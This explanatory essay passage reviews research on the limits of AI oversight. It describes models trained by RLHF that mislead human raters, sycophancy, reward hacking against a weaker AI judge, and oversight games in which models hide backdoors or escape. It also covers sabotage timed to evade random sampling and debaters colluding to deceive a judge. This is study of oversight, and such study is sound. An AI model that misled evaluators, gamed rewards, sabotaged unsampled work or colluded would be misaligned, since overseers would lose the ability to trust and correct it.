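A model trained on judges' verdicts can learn to produce outputs that the judges wrongly approve. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) found that this happens with human judges in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. According to *The Policy Cliff* (2025), people's assessments of the model's performance rose by 9.4 points after this training, while its actual performance fell by 1.8.

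Wen and colleagues also trained a model only on whether its answers were correct. It answered correctly more often, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading questions, its explanations were often unconvincing, and people tended to say they were unsure. Correctness and persuasiveness are therefore separate skills, and approval rewards persuasiveness even when correctness doesn't improve.

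*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) examines how training on human preferences can make a model agree with a user's mistakes. If people prefer answers that accept the premise of their question, a reward model trained on those preferences can learn to score agreement highly. Further training then makes the model agree more often. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because training favours the answers that judges approve, whatever their reasons.

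Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, found the same problem when the judge was a weaker AI model. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems and had the smaller Flash Lite judge whether each solution was correct. As training went on, the judge's approval kept rising while the solutions became less accurate. The researchers could measure the drop in accuracy because they had the correct answers, which they kept out of the training.

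They then also trained the same model as a critic, rewarding it for convincing the judge that a solution was wrong. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% without a critic, and no longer fell afterwards. Training directly on the right answers gave 77.3%.

This success depended on a word limit. In early trials without one, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was right. Hackenburg and colleagues found that much of AI's advantage in persuading people also came from saying more. Limiting critiques to 150 words solved the problem in the debates, but it also stopped the critic from explaining complicated errors. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach models to exploit the judge unless developers add restrictions like this. Developers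 would find it much harder to tell whether their restrictions had worked if the problems had no known answers.

### Larger gaps in ability

The judges in these experiments were only moderately weaker than the debaters, while premise 3 concerns a far more capable system. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how oversight changes as the gap grows. They modeled oversight as a game between a Guard, which oversees, and a Houdini, which tries to evade oversight. Language models of varying ability played both roles, and each received separate Elo ratings as Guard and as Houdini, calculated with the formula used in chess.

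They compared these with a rough measure of general ability, the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. In their theory, a model's skill at a game stays constant until the model has enough general ability to play, then rises linearly with general ability, and finally levels off at a maximum.

Engels and colleagues also considered overseeing in stages. People could use a model they trust to oversee a slightly stronger one, then use the stronger model to oversee one that is stronger still. A smaller gap makes each stage more likely to succeed, but every stage has to succeed. If each of two stages works 70% of the time, the chain works 49% of the time. They calculated the best number of stages for each game and the chance of success when the final system is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability.

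| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify the one player who is secretly eliminating them | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

Debate's estimated success rate of 51.7% is barely above the 50% a judge would get by picking a side at random. It is by far the highest rate among the games, but in the others random play almost never succeeds.

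These numbers don't forecast how often real oversight will fail. They are based on the assumptions that skill keeps rising in a straight line and that success at one stage doesn't affect the next. The models were prompted to play adversaries, and another language model decided whether the AI in Wargames had escaped. The games also provide little evidence about unforeseen strategies. More capable models did better at Backdoor Code because more of their backdoors worked, not because the backdoors were better hidden, and in Wargames they escaped no more often than weaker models.

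In three of the four games, skill at overseeing rose faster with general ability than skill at evading oversight did. This is encouraging for oversight by AI models, which improve with each generation. People don't improve that way, so they benefit only if they can trust the models that help them.

### Attention, volume and loss of skill

Judges in experiments see one case at a time and have a reason to concentrate. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* reviews what happens when people oversee AI agents at work. Agents work faster than people can follow and keep asking for permission to continue, so users develop approval fatigue and stop paying close attention to what they approve. Experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its stated plan or that code is correct if it passes its tests.

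Overseers may also lose the skills they need. The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are to take over when it fails, which Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony of automation. The review argues that the same is happening with AI agents, though it is a position paper and some of its evidence is self-reported. It also warns that if developers treat a tired user's approvals as signs of success, they may train agents to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make later users even less careful. This warning is a natural extension of Wen and colleagues' result.

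An overseer also needs the power to act on what she notices. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without enabling them to prevent it. They recommend dividing the work. In a hospital that uses AI to look for bleeding in brain scans, a radiologist can correct a mistake in one patient's report, but a gradual fall in accuracy may be visible only to somebody who examines results over weeks.

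Some remedies do not rely on overseers noticing that their attention has slipped. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests having overseers record their own decision before they see the agent's, and regularly do the task without AI. Organisations can also plant known errors in an agent's work and count how many the overseer catches. This measures accuracy directly, whereas people judge their own accuracy poorly.

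### Where overseers still need to judge motives

Premise 4 is false for work that people or programs can check completely before anyone uses it. For most other work, checking covers only part of what matters, and overseers have to decide how much to trust the rest.

Overseers often compromise by inspecting only a sample of an agent's outputs. Suppose an overseer checks one in every 20, chosen at random. If the agent makes honest mistakes in 10% of its outputs, she will find about five mistakes for every thousand outputs it produces, and know that something is wrong. But if it sabotages a single important output, she has only a 5% chance of catching it, and less if the agent can predict what she will inspect. Sampling is therefore enough only if she can assume that the agent's failures are not deliberate, which is a judgement about its motives. An alignment audit may give her some evidence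 for that assumption.

Advice with distant effects requires a similar judgement. The education ministry could check that the system's sources exist and that its short-term predictions come true. It would still have to judge whether the system was trying to help children read or to win the ministry's approval, because both aims could produce the same early results.

Debate reduces the judge's need to trust either debater, but the judge still has to trust that the two are opponents. Engels and colleagues point out that advanced systems might collaborate to deceive the judge, and many experiments use two copies of the same model. Training rewards each copy for defeating the other, but behaviour alone can't prove that either has this goal.

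The problem is hardest when overseers decide how much lasting authority to give a system. If they let it manage a company's accounts for a year, they are approving thousands of actions it has not yet taken, so there is no finished work for them or a critic to check.
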